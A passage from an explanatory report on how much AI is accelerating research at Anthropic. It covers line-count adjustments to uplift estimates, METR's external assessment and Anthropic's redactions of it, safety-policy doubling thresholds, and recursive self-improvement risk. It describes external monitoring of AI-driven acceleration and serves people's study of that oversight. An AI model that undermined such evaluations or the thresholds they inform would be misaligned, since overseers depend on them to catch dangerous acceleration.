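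All of these calculations assume that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did before. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that. Among ten developers who finished tasks in both conditions, completed changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa takes 1.83 as a tentative central estimate. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 gives an adjusted increase of about 4.4 times, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

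Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Anthropic's output per person rose to 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and later eight times. AI was already writing most of the code when output was at 2.5 times, so a further switch to wordier code probably did not cause the later growth. But Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

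The additional code may also go into Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them easy. Kwa's examples from METR include making a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa thinks AI usually speeds up such work by a factor of less than 25, so a task that would take an hour to code by hand should be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of ordinary coding.

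Nate Rush, who worked on both of METR's trials, agreed that a 2x uplift was plausible but thought Kwa relied too heavily on one measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, with half of researchers' time spent coding, that gives an uplift of about 1.6x.

Kwa's own central estimate was about 2.5x. It could be too low, because AI probably helps with work other than coding. A 1.3x gain on that work would raise the Cobb-Douglas estimate from 2.83x to 3.22x.

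Anthropic had written in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Both statements could be true, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in research is the uplift raised to the power of 0.55 when computing power stays the same. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up research by 1.77x, and doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of 3.5x.

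### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a weak staff survey. METR also thought the report overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It recommended that Anthropic provide other evidence that would give earlier warning.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October. A small METR team studied test scores for released and unreleased models, staffing figures, employee surveys, and the computing power used for training. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's access to the company's systems and unreleased models was restricted.

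In the assessment, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-defined tasks in a one-sentence summary, writing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on more open-ended work could differ.

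The public part of the estimate rests mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Researchers plot the index against each model's date and compare the slope before and after October 2025. A change from 10 points a year to 20 would mean that progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic could include models it had not released. This matters because the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors.

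Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the test scores, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other laboratories. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that, based on its overall judgment, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. Unlike the confidence intervals in METR's trials, neither range comes from random assignment.

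A faster pace also does not prove that AI caused it. METR had no similar laboratory without AI to compare with Anthropic, so it had to compare Anthropic with its own past and consider other causes one at a time. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

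Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7x. This matches taking 80% of the 2x acceleration on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Taking 80% of the added speed would give 1.8x.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose when this happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR writes that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other AI developers move faster.

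Readers can therefore check some parts of the assessment better than others. They can see the index and argue about its slope, but Anthropic removed the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Mowshowitz adds that the company also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks but kept METR's conclusion that it found no clear ones.

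The full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to weigh it.

METR's access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

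The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. As Cotra describes the version in force since July, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

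### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If each normally accounts for half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

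Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, so making methods improve three times as fast would take nine times as much effective labor. A 2x to 3x speedup in methods therefore implies a labor uplift of about 4x to 9x. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work.

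This is four times Kwa's estimate of 2.5x, which described the second quarter. Anthropic's models improved in the meantime, but much of the gap comes from different assumptions. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of only 3.5x. Cotra calculates what it would take to double the growth in models' abilities, and part of that growth comes from computing power that researchers do not control.

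Cotra finds it notable that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, but METR's trials and surveys give little reason to treat such reports as confirmation. Cotra's reasoning gives about 6x if one assumes that better methods normally account for two thirds of progress instead of half, and leaves out the adjustment for harder problems.

### Google DeepMind's different conclusion

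A month before METR published its assessment, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The two findings are compatible. If AI automates only some steps, the steps people still do can limit the overall pace, as code review did at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data. And if improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal just by keeping progress at its old rate.

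Anthropic may really have accelerated more than DeepMind, for example by using AI more heavily in its research. But Google assessed itself, while METR assessed Anthropic from outside, and the two may have measured progress differently. At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, 1.1x, the company's progress would also look almost steady.
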